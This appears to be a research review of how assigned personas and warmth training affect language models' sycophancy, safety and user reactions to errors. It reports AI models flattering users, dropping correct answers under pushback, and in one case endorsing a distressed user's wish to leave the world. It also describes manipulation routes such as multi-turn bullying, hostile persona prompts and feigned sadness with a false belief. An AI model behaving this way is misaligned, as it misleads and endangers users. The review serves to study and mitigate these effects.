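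Low conscientiousness may also make a model easier to sway. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 and four open models to adopt high, medium and low levels of each Big Five trait. Prompts for low conscientiousness led to significantly worse results on tests of truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, the researchers disputed a model's answer and checked whether it changed.

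These prompts described the character as "extremely negligent, and extremely careless", among other things. A model that follows such a description should make more mistakes, and in some models general knowledge scores fell too. In others, general knowledge scores hardly changed but safety scores still did, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the safety results.

### Pressure to produce harmful content

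Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Bullying the Machine*, found that models playing agreeable characters tended to give in less when bullied for harmful information, though we might expect such characters to yield to avoid conflict. They had one language model put psychological pressure on another over five rounds of conversation. The target model played a character with one Big Five trait strengthened or weakened, or had no persona. A third model checked whether any of the target's replies were unsafe.

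Across four target models, unsafe replies were more common when the assigned persona was less agreeable, less conscientious or more extraverted, and less common with the opposite settings. Neuroticism and openness had smaller effects.

This is compatible with the results on sycophancy, because an agreeable person is considerate towards everyone, including people outside the conversation. A kind character can agree that remote work is productive without harming anyone, but it should care about the victim of a crime it is asked to help with. The prompts for weak agreeableness described someone cold, rude and quarrelsome, who would presumably care less. Xu and colleagues instead cite psychological research linking low agreeableness to being bullied, but their results don't require the model to have anything like a victim's psychology.

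The traits are also hard to separate. When Llama 3.1 8B took a personality test in character, the prompt for strong extraversion raised its agreeableness score from 39 to 48 out of 50, close to the 49 produced by the prompt for strong agreeableness. Yet the extraverted character tended to be less safe than the plain model, while the agreeable character tended to be safer. So something other than agreeableness must explain at least part of the difference, perhaps the extraverted character's talkativeness.

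The pattern was much less consistent in a larger test with 520 harmful requests and a fifth target model. Xu and colleagues compared the plain models with versions low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, both under pressure and when the other model just repeated the request. Low agreeableness raised the rate of unsafe conversations in six of ten comparisons, and low conscientiousness did so in seven of ten.

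When requests were repeated without added pressure, low agreeableness increased the unsafe rate from 2% to 11% in Llama 3.1 8B but reduced it from 49% to 4% in a Gemma 3 model. A developer therefore cannot infer from one model's results that a persona will be safe on another. Adding pressure made two of the plain models safer and three less safe.

Xu and colleagues also report that unsafe replies became more likely with every round. But they counted a conversation as unsafe from its first unsafe reply onwards, so this rate could not have fallen. It can rise even if the risk in each round stays the same, because five rounds offer more chances to fail than one.

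### Long conversations

A persona's effects can also fade as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, such as Michael Scott, the clueless manager in *The Office*, and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The researchers prepared two kinds of conversation for each character. In one, a user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user asked for ordinary things, such as a recipe or a travel plan. Both lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in a large public collection.

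Because a separate conversation for every test question would have been too expensive, the researchers stopped each conversation at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and inserted the question there. To measure safety, they used the 450 questions of XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. A language model classified each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched a human rater's on 49 of 50 sample replies.

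At the start, the characters followed more harmful requests than the plain models and refused more harmless ones. As conversations went on, they refused harmful requests more often and approached the plain models' rate. Refusals of harmless requests rose only in the interviews. After 102 interview rounds, for example, Gemini in the role of the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address, saying she wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". Without a persona, Gemini explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world.

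The characters' initial weakness may be smaller than it appears, because the judge counted only explicit refusals as refusals. When asked about attacking a politician, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott joked about exposing out-of-touch politicians. Such a reply counts as following the request, although it gives no help with violence.

The characters also became more like the plain models in other ways. The researchers used software to find word combinations that distinguished a character's replies from the plain model's, and by the end it found 41% fewer (95% confidence interval: 37% to 46%). Characters faded faster when users made ordinary requests than when they asked about the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona prompt's effect. The changes were smaller in larger models but did not disappear.

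A single-question safety test may therefore overstate how much a prompted persona affects the rest of a long conversation. But most conversations are short, and a user who wants harmful content can ask for it at the start. The simulated users in this experiment also weren't trying to make the model yield through repeated pressure.

### The Assistant Axis

Luz de Araujo and colleagues observed models returning to their ordinary manner in their responses. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that manner in the internal workings of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

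As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving in a particular direction through this space changes the numbers in a fixed pattern, and some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text, such as its tone. Lu and colleagues found a direction for the default assistant character in four steps:

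1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and pirate. With each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. It also answered them as its ordinary self.
2. Another model checked the replies, and the researchers discarded those that did not show the role.
3. They averaged the activations over all the remaining replies for each role, which gave one point per role and one for the default assistant.
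4. They subtracted the average of the role points from the assistant's point. The result is an arrow from the typical role towards the assistant, which they call the Assistant Axis.

Comparing any two sets of replies would produce a direction, so the researchers checked whether this one was important. They used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, that direction was close to the Assistant Axis, and the default assistant lay almost at one end of it. Characters inside these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

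The researchers told Qwen to be a software debugger and pushed its activations along the axis, away from the assistant, while it wrote. It then introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, instead of as Qwen. Pushing further often produced mystical or theatrical language.

In these tests, prompts that assigned a hostile character raised the rate of harmful answers from at most 4.5% to between 65% and 89%. Shifting the model's activations towards the assistant persona reduced that rate significantly. The model usually still replied, but with a harmless alternative, such as organising a boycott of a company instead of sabotaging it.

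The axis seems to exist before a model becomes a chatbot. Lu and colleagues also pushed activations along it in two models that had no assistant training, and these models then more often described themselves as friendly or kind, or as having a supportive job such as therapist. This fits the system view that good conduct comes with the character.

### Drifting away from the assistant

A model can move along the axis even when no one assigns it a role. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama claimed a special relationship with a distressed user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

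The direction of drift depends on what the user talks about. A user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but not how far it had moved since its last reply. Practical requests brought the assistant back. Qwen, playing a broker of illegal financial information, returned to its usual range after several requests for explanations, and then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. The ordinary requests in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment may have had the same effect, which would explain why the characters faded into the ordinary assistant over time.

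Very long tasks may still cause models to drift from the assistant character. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 recent models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so it is not evidence that they became easier to manipulate.

Distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers only moderately. Lu and colleagues had a model play one of the 275 roles before asking it a harmful question. The further its first reply lay from the assistant, the more often it answered harmfully (r between 0.39 and 0.52). Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but characters far from it varied widely in how often they answered harmfully. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues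 (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a separate direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers, and an evil persona reversed its ranking of harmful and harmless tasks.

### Holding a model near the assistant

Constantly pushing a model towards the assistant could make it worse at ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore intervened only when the model strayed too far, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it applies the rule

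new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model's position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If its position is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the model back to 5. Everything about the activations that is unrelated to the axis stays the same.

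The researchers set τ close to the assistant's typical position and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the hostile persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also improved replies to distressed users in replayed conversations. The capped Llama recognised the signs of a crisis and suggested the user seek contact with other people.

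After a 60% reduction, a model that had complied with 80% of the harmful requests would still comply with about 32%. Lu and colleagues also chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests they report results on, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on other tests. None of the three models was among the most capable at the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Representing the assistant persona with a single straight line is also a simplification. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the one true location of the assistant.

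The axis may help explain the personality results. Traits close to the default assistant include calm, methodical and conscientious, and in Llama also patient, diplomatic and supportive. The traits furthest away include flippant, sarcastic, petty and disorganised. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that agreeable and conscientious characters tended to produce fewer unsafe replies. It also suggests that a playful or sarcastic persona starts further from the model's usual safeguards, although some personas, such as a joker or an angel, can be far from the assistant and still harmless.

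Keeping a model close to its default assistant character might prevent some harmful replies, but it is unlikely to cure sycophancy. In Shah and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the default assistant agreed with users far more than the typical character did. GPT-5.4-mini without a persona also gave up many correct answers under pressure.

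## Does training a warm, informal character weaken a model?

The main evidence on trained personas comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. The models they trained to be warm made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A later experiment suggests that, at least in small models, much of this effect may come from the training data rather than the warmth.

### Warm and casual at once

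*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions GPT-4o received for rewriting the training replies. GPT-4o had to keep every fact but write like the user's closest and most supportive friend. Half of the style instructions concerned warmth, such as reassuring users and validating their feelings. The other half required a "relaxed, conversational, and down-to-earth informal style", with contractions, an inclusive "we" and occasional asides.

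The models therefore learned to be casual as well as warm, which makes the study relevant to informal personas. But none of them learned one trait without the other, so the study can't show whether warmth or informality caused the errors.

The researchers' measure of warmth doesn't separate warmth from informality either. It compares how likely a reply is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said", and casual writing probably scores higher too. Scores rose mostly during the first two passes through the training data, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

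The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The researchers asked each question on its own and with added sentences about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or what was at stake. They then repeated every version with a wrong belief added. GPT-4o marked 439,792 answers, and it agreed with two human raters on 90% and 86% of a sample.

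### Uneven losses

Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract describes the worse cases. In the earlier version's detailed results, only about a third of the model-condition combinations show a gap of at least 10 points, and most of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. The table gives the increase in error rate, in percentage points, for four of the conditions.

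| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong belief | Sad user with wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The warm models' error rate was 7.6 points higher than the original models' when users stated no belief and 11 points higher when users stated a wrong one. The wrong belief therefore widened the gap by only about 3.4 points. The warm models were more sycophantic, but most of their extra errors when users stated a wrong belief seem to reflect lower accuracy in general.

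Sadness had the largest effect of any added context. On questions without a wrong belief, it widened the average gap from 7.4 to 11.9 points. It widened the gap in Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. Sadness changed the accuracy of each original model by at most 1.3 points.

### Percentage points and percentages

The press release by Rocher and colleagues reports that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", but the range in the paper is in percentage points. The two can differ a great deal. When a sad user stated a wrong belief, the original Qwen got 23.2% of answers wrong and the warm version 50.7%. We can describe this change in three ways:

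- The error rate rose by 27.5 percentage points (50.7 − 23.2).
- The warm model made 119% more mistakes (27.5 ÷ 23.2).
- It was 36% less accurate, because the share of correct answers fell from 76.8% to 49.3%.

The press release therefore understates the relative increase in mistakes, which averaged about 60% across the four tasks. On plain questions, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 8.2% to 12.2%, an increase of only 4 percentage points but about 50% more mistakes.

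### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics to check whether warmth training had made them worse at everything. Only Llama 3.1 8B did clearly worse, losing 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability may therefore explain some of that model's errors, but probably not those of the others. A company that ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem in most of the models.

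Training for warmth changed refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, by no more than 2 points. Mistral Small refused only about half of the requests both before and after training. These results rule out a general loss of safeguards, which training can cause, but the researchers don't report testing harmful requests combined with sadness or other emotional appeals.

The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. This could have lowered their scores, because GPT-4o was instructed to mark an answer correct if any part of it was correct, and a longer answer is more likely to contain something correct. Adjusting for length reduced the average gap only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

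Refusals could also have distorted the comparison, because the researchers excluded them from every task except disinformation. The original Llama 3.1 8B declined 708 of 14,000 medical questions, while the warm version declined only 56. If the original mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly, excluding them made it look more accurate. This can't explain the whole effect, since the two versions of GPT-4o declined about equally often.

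The cold models are the most important control. They stayed about as accurate as the originals, so training on these conversations doesn't always cause errors. Because the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, any facts GPT-4o lost in the first rewriting would usually be missing from both. Lost facts are therefore an unlikely cause of the warm models' errors.

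But the cold replies were also more direct and less casual, and training on them raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 4 to 8 points. If a direct style improves accuracy, that gain could hide damage from the training itself. To detect such damage, the researchers would have needed to train other models on ChatGPT's original replies.

Warmth instructions in a system prompt, without any training, can cause errors, but whether they do depends on the model. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate in 15 of 18 conditions. In the other three, the user stated a wrong belief while angry, sad or facing high stakes.

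### Is warmth really to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took 15,870 conversations from the collection Ibrahim and colleagues used and trained three small models on several versions of them, including one with the original replies and one with warm rewrites. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three sets of factual questions that both studies used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA).

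| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the multi-turn training conversations and the tests, which mostly ask a single factual question. They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. When these examples had warm replies, average accuracy on the same three sets fell by no more than 1 point in any model.

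This result seriously challenges the warmth explanation for small models but is weaker evidence about larger ones. Llama 3.1 8B was also the model that lost general knowledge in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, while their cold versions of three larger models kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which may itself have caused more damage.

The form of the tests matters too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. A model that only has to pick an option has little chance to soften an unwelcome fact. On a multiple-choice test, most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did as well as the originals.

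Warmth may still affect honesty under pressure. Shi and colleagues tested whether models under pressure contradict the beliefs they state without it. Honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points after the models were trained on warm replies to the 4,803 examples. Models trained on the same examples with a tone suited to each topic were more honest than the warm ones in all three cases. With the larger set of conversations, however, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies. The test has only 125 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

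Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions. The remarks reduced the accuracy of two warm models by at most 5 points on the three factual sets. That drop is smaller than the effect of sadness in three of Ibrahim and colleagues' models, but Shi and colleagues combined the results for all four emotions, so the effect of sadness alone could be larger.

### Newer models and other methods

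Even the strongest model in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It reports that eight models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. About half of these new failures were severe.

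Current models can therefore still lose warmth when a developer asks for accuracy, but this doesn't show that training them to be warmer would make them less accurate. Testing that would require repeating the warmth training on a current model.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested only one training method, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Large companies often add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on one small model, with a reward centred on empathy. Its replies became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. This single training run is only preliminary evidence that the problem extends to other methods.

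Neither study shows that a model can't be both warm and accurate. One possible solution is to vary the tone, so that a model is warm with a grieving user but direct about arithmetic. Shi and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B this way on the 4,803 examples raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model still gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time.

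Training a model directly to disagree may work better. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back against its chatbot Claude, and in 9% of the others. The company trained Claude to keep its judgement when users pushed back in practice conversations about relationships. In a later test on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, and it did not report whether Opus 4.7 was as warm.

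### What developers have tested

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a personality, so it could compare a warm character with a terse one in a current product. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented four options, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI reported that all four met its internal standard on sycophancy, but it gave no separate figures and did not explain the standard.

OpenAI then made GPT-5's default manner warmer because users had found it too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy". This suggests that making a model slightly warmer need not make it more sycophantic. But OpenAI described the changes as subtle, with touches such as "Good question", whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for extreme warmth.

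Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI renamed its Listener personality Friendly and its Robot personality Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Publishing error rates for each personality would help users choose among them. If Quirky and Friendly had different error rates, that might also help researchers distinguish the effects of playfulness from those of warmth.

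Comparing personality options could still miss changes that affect all of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company rewarded its model for playful replies when it used the Nerdy personality. The reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

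Talk of goblins is mostly harmless, but a tendency to agree with users might spread in the same way. If it did, the Friendly and Efficient personalities could get similar scores because both had become more sycophantic. To detect this, a company would have to compare the model with a version from before the personality training.

In December 2025, Anthropic also reported evidence of a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It gave its models real conversations in which earlier versions might have been sycophantic, and checked whether the new models changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes the pattern to the trade-off because it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users might sometimes find excessive. But the three models differ in other ways, and Opus did very well on another test of sycophancy, so this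 is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only a model's warmth would provide.

### Mistaken users and attackers

A model that gives way to a mistaken or unhappy user won't necessarily give way to an attacker. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory, but no more likely to help with a harmful request. Helping with a harmful request requires a model to go against its training to refuse, whereas endorsing the theory only requires it to avoid contradicting the user.

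The distinction is less clear when the attacker wants a false statement. A model receives the same text from someone who believes that Hitler escaped to Argentina and from someone who only wants a chatbot to endorse the claim. An attacker could therefore state a false belief and pretend to be sad. Warmth training seems to make a model easier to manipulate in this way, even if it doesn't weaken refusals.

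Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested the link between sycophancy and refusals more directly in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained three Qwen 3.5 models on sycophantic replies. For some versions, they added an activation pattern associated with sycophancy during training, so that the model had less need to learn the behaviour itself, then removed the pattern before testing. In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary training on the same replies, but increased refusals of harmful requests by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusals became less common.

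When the researchers added a sentence urging the model to comply, however, ordinary training on sycophantic replies substantially weakened refusals. The best version of the largest model recovered about 95% of the loss. Sycophancy may therefore matter little when someone asks plainly for something harmful, but more when they apply pressure. These models learned excessive flattery and validation, which is more extreme than warmth. Still, the result is a reason to test warm models on harmful requests that include emotional appeals, since their normal refusal rate on AdvBench may not hold under pressure.

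## Is the same mistake judged differently under another persona?

A persona can change how often a system makes mistakes, but it might also change how people react to the same mistake. In experiments that keep the mistake constant, the persona often affects people's judgement, but no kind of persona is always forgiven more. The effect depends on the user's mood, whether the agent corrects the mistake, and whether the researchers measure satisfaction, abuse or blame. Most of the experiments involve minor customer service mistakes, so they provide less evidence about harmful or offensive replies.

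### One error in three voices

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) had 40 people (21 women and 19 men) order shopping from six voice assistants. The participants thought they were testing a prototype smart speaker, but an experimenter behind a partition chose its replies. Each assistant mistook one item on the list for something that sounds the same, such as "flour" for "flower", and got it right on the second attempt. It then either apologised or offered a $10 credit. All six had neutral names, such as Galaxy and Dot. Two had a feminine voice, two a masculine one and two a voice the researchers intended to be ambiguous.

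The voice made no significant difference to how satisfied people were with the handling of the error. People were significantly more satisfied with a credit (an average score of 4.47) than with an apology (4.22).

People did rate the assistants with feminine voices as warmer than those with ambiguous voices (4.03 against 3.79) and more competent than those with masculine voices (4.00 against 3.83). Both differences are small, about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. Mahmood and Huang had expected the masculine voices to seem more competent, and suggest that the feminine voices did because people associate women with assisting roles.

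These ratings may have little to do with the errors. Every assistant made an error, so the feminine voice might have scored just as well without one. The feminine and masculine voices also came from different text-to-speech services, and participants found the feminine one the most humanlike, so some may have preferred it because it was the better synthetic voice.

According to the paper's abstract, men preferred apologetic feminine assistants to apologetic masculine ones. This "preference" is a count of the men's visible reactions, which averaged 1.47 per task with the apologetic feminine assistants and 0.61 with the apologetic masculine ones. The count included frowns and head-shaking as well as smiles, laughs and nods, so it measures how much the men reacted rather than what they liked. It excluded reactions to the error itself, which did not differ significantly between voices.

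Men also interrupted the assistant while it was still making its mistake in 19.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for women. The assistant's voice had no significant effect on how often users interrupted, so the finding is about users rather than personas.

Mahmood and Huang included the ambiguous voice, made by raising the masculine voice two semitones, to see whether it would reduce stereotyping. They interpret its lower warmth score as a hopeful sign. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), a pilot group rated it 3.25, but participants in the main experiment rated it 3.93, so most of them probably heard a somewhat masculine voice. Participants also found it the most robotic of the three voices, which could explain why it seemed less warm.

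Gender may matter more when an AI lets someone down on purpose. In Cui and Yasseri's experiment, female-labelled AI managers lost more trust than male-labelled ones when they withheld an award. People may blame a misheard word on bad software but see refusing an award as a choice.

### Helper, victim or persecutor

An agent's manner after an error can matter more than its voice. In *You are an Idiot!* (2020), Brendel, Greve and colleagues asked 169 people, almost all from Germany, to book a tyre change with a chatbot. The chatbot had a man's name and photograph and introduced itself as a personal assistant at a car dealership. It first offered an appointment at 11 p.m. on a Sunday more than a year away. When the user declined, it asked the user for another time, rejected it, and then offered a suitable one.

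The chatbot took one of three roles from Karpman's model of abusive relationships. The helper said "please" and "thank you" and used positive words. The victim apologised constantly and, at the end, said it still made many mistakes. The persecutor gave orders and blamed the user for not accepting its first offer. The table shows average satisfaction and frustration on a scale from 1 to 8, and how many users wrote something abusive.

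| Role | Satisfaction | Frustration | Abusive users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 4.52 | 3.81 | 0% |
| Victim | 4.83 | 3.72 | 17% |
| Persecutor | 3.17 | 4.15 | 38% |

Frustration did not differ significantly among the three groups. Yet nobody abused the helper, while about 10 of the 59 people who met the victim abused it. The victim's users were no less satisfied than the helper's, so dissatisfaction does not explain the abuse either. Constant apologies may make a bot look like an easy target.

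One researcher, working alone, coded the messages for abuse and counted sarcasm, irony and words in capitals as well as insults. The category therefore included fairly mild replies, such as a sarcastic response to being offered a tyre change at 11 pm next year. The booking error was the same in every group, but the persecutor also blamed users for its mistake, which gave them a second reason to be annoyed.

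Li and colleagues found that the tone of a bot's reply hardly affected whether offensive users offended again. Together with that finding, this result suggests that tone may do more to prevent a first insult than to prevent further ones. However, participants in the booking experiment knew that no real appointment depended on the bot, and people who needed their car fixed might be less patient with any of the three roles.

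### Three effects of humanlikeness

In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) compared a humanlike agent with a plainer one in two online experiments. In the first, with 175 participants, both agents worked without errors, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, with 201 participants, both agents made a series of errors, and the resulting frustration led to aggression, especially among impulsive people.

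When the agents made errors, seeing an agent as humanlike affected users in three ways:

1. It directly increased their frustration with the errors.
2. It made them more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration.
3. It made frustrated users less likely to choose highly offensive words.

The first two effects work against each other, so the overall effect on frustration depends on their sizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a humanlike design directly adds 0.3 points of frustration. It also adds 0.5 points of satisfaction, and each point of satisfaction removes 0.4 points of frustration. The overall effect is

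0.3 − (0.5 × 0.4) = +0.1

so users become slightly more frustrated. If each point of satisfaction removed 0.8 points instead, the result would be −0.1, and the same design would calm people down. Two companies could therefore make their bots equally humanlike and get opposite results, for instance because one bot provides a better service between its errors.

The third effect means that the number of abusive messages and their severity can change separately. A company that only counted abusive messages could miss that users had become milder.

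The second effect is the least certain. Researchers can control an agent's design but not how humanlike each user finds it, and users who are satisfied for other reasons may rate the agent as more human. Brendel and colleagues' 2020 experiment measured humanness partly by asking participants whether the bot seemed competent and polite. If the later study used similar questions, its humanness and satisfaction ratings would be correlated almost by definition.

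### Angry and sad customers

The user's mood can reverse the effect of a humanlike design. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. In the angry version, the delivery had also been late and customer service had passed them around. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and said "I". Both bots gave the same help and ended by promising that a representative would get in touch, so it was unclear whether the problem would be solved.

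A separate experiment with the same design used a sad story instead of an angry one. The table shows average ratings on a scale of one to five stars.

| Customer's mood | Plain bot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Angry people rated Jamie lower than the plain bot, and sad people rated Jamie higher. The difference for people in a neutral mood was not significant. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger makes people look for someone to hold responsible and punish, while sadness does not. Sad people may also have wanted company, which Jamie could provide better.

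Another experiment used only the angry mood and asked 365 people to rate the company on a seven-point scale. When the bot left the outcome uncertain, the company scored 5.06 with the plain bot, 4.69 with Jamie without a picture, and 4.28 with the full version of Jamie. When the bot answered every question and confirmed that the camera would arrive in time, the company's ratings were about the same for all three versions. A humanlike persona therefore seems to lower angry customers' ratings mainly when the bot cannot solve their problem. However, the test of whether solving the problem changes the persona's effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

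Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 real chats with a phone company's bot, which had the picture and biography of a young woman. All customers met the same bot, so the researchers counted how often each customer typed its name, as a sign of treating it like a person. Typing the name more often went with lower ratings in chats that contained angry words, but made no difference otherwise.

This part of the evidence is weak. Customers rated only 7.5% of the chats, and the key result was borderline significant. A chat that is going badly may also make a customer both get angry and start addressing the bot by name. The experiments are more convincing because they randomly assigned which participants encountered Jamie.

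### Cuteness and humour

*Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which an AI assistant failed to provide a service properly. Customers were more tolerant of the failure when the assistant had a cute appearance, voice and writing style.

People may forgive a cute assistant more for at least two reasons. Its features resemble those of a small child, which may make people feel protective. They may also expect less of it. To tell these apart, researchers could ask people what they expect before anything goes wrong. If people expected the same of cute and plain assistants but still forgave the cute one more, protectiveness would be the better explanation.

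Cuteness is related to youth, but a designer can't assume that it works the same way for a teenage or young adult persona, because few people feel protective towards, for example, a sarcastic 19-year-old.

Humour seems less helpful, at least in an apology. Mahmood and Huang describe an experiment by Ge and colleagues in which a smart speaker apologised for its errors either neutrally or with a joke. People found the neutral apology more sincere and better at repairing the relationship. In an earlier experiment by Mahmood and Huang, people found an assistant more intelligent and likeable when it both apologised seriously and accepted the blame than when it did only one or neither.

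These experiments varied only the apology, not the assistant's whole persona. People may find a joke less flippant from an assistant that has joked all along than from a formal one, because they have learned to expect it. Still, a company could keep a playful persona and have it stop joking when something goes wrong.

### Blame for a named algorithm

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) studied how people judge a company after its software makes a mistake. In one experiment, 372 people read that an investment company had lost its customers' money. The cause was a financial manager, a financial algorithm or "financial algorithm program Charles", depending on the version they read. Participants rated the company on five scales, such as bad to good. They also decided how much of a possible $5 bonus to give to a food charity through the company.

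| Source of the error | Rating of the company | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.25 | $2.05 |
| Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |
| Financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |

People judged the mistake more leniently when an unnamed algorithm had made it, but giving the algorithm a name removed nearly all of that leniency. Because only the name changed, the comparison is close to an ideal test of how a surface cue affects judgment.

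Srinivasan and Abi suggest that a name makes people see more of a mind in the software and so hold it more responsible. However, Charles hardly seemed more human than the unnamed algorithm. When asked how far the source of the error was human, participants gave Charles 4.26 out of 7, the unnamed algorithm 4.15 and the manager 5.84. People can see a mind in something they know isn't human, but the experiment did not measure whether they did. It also tested only one name, which was a man's.

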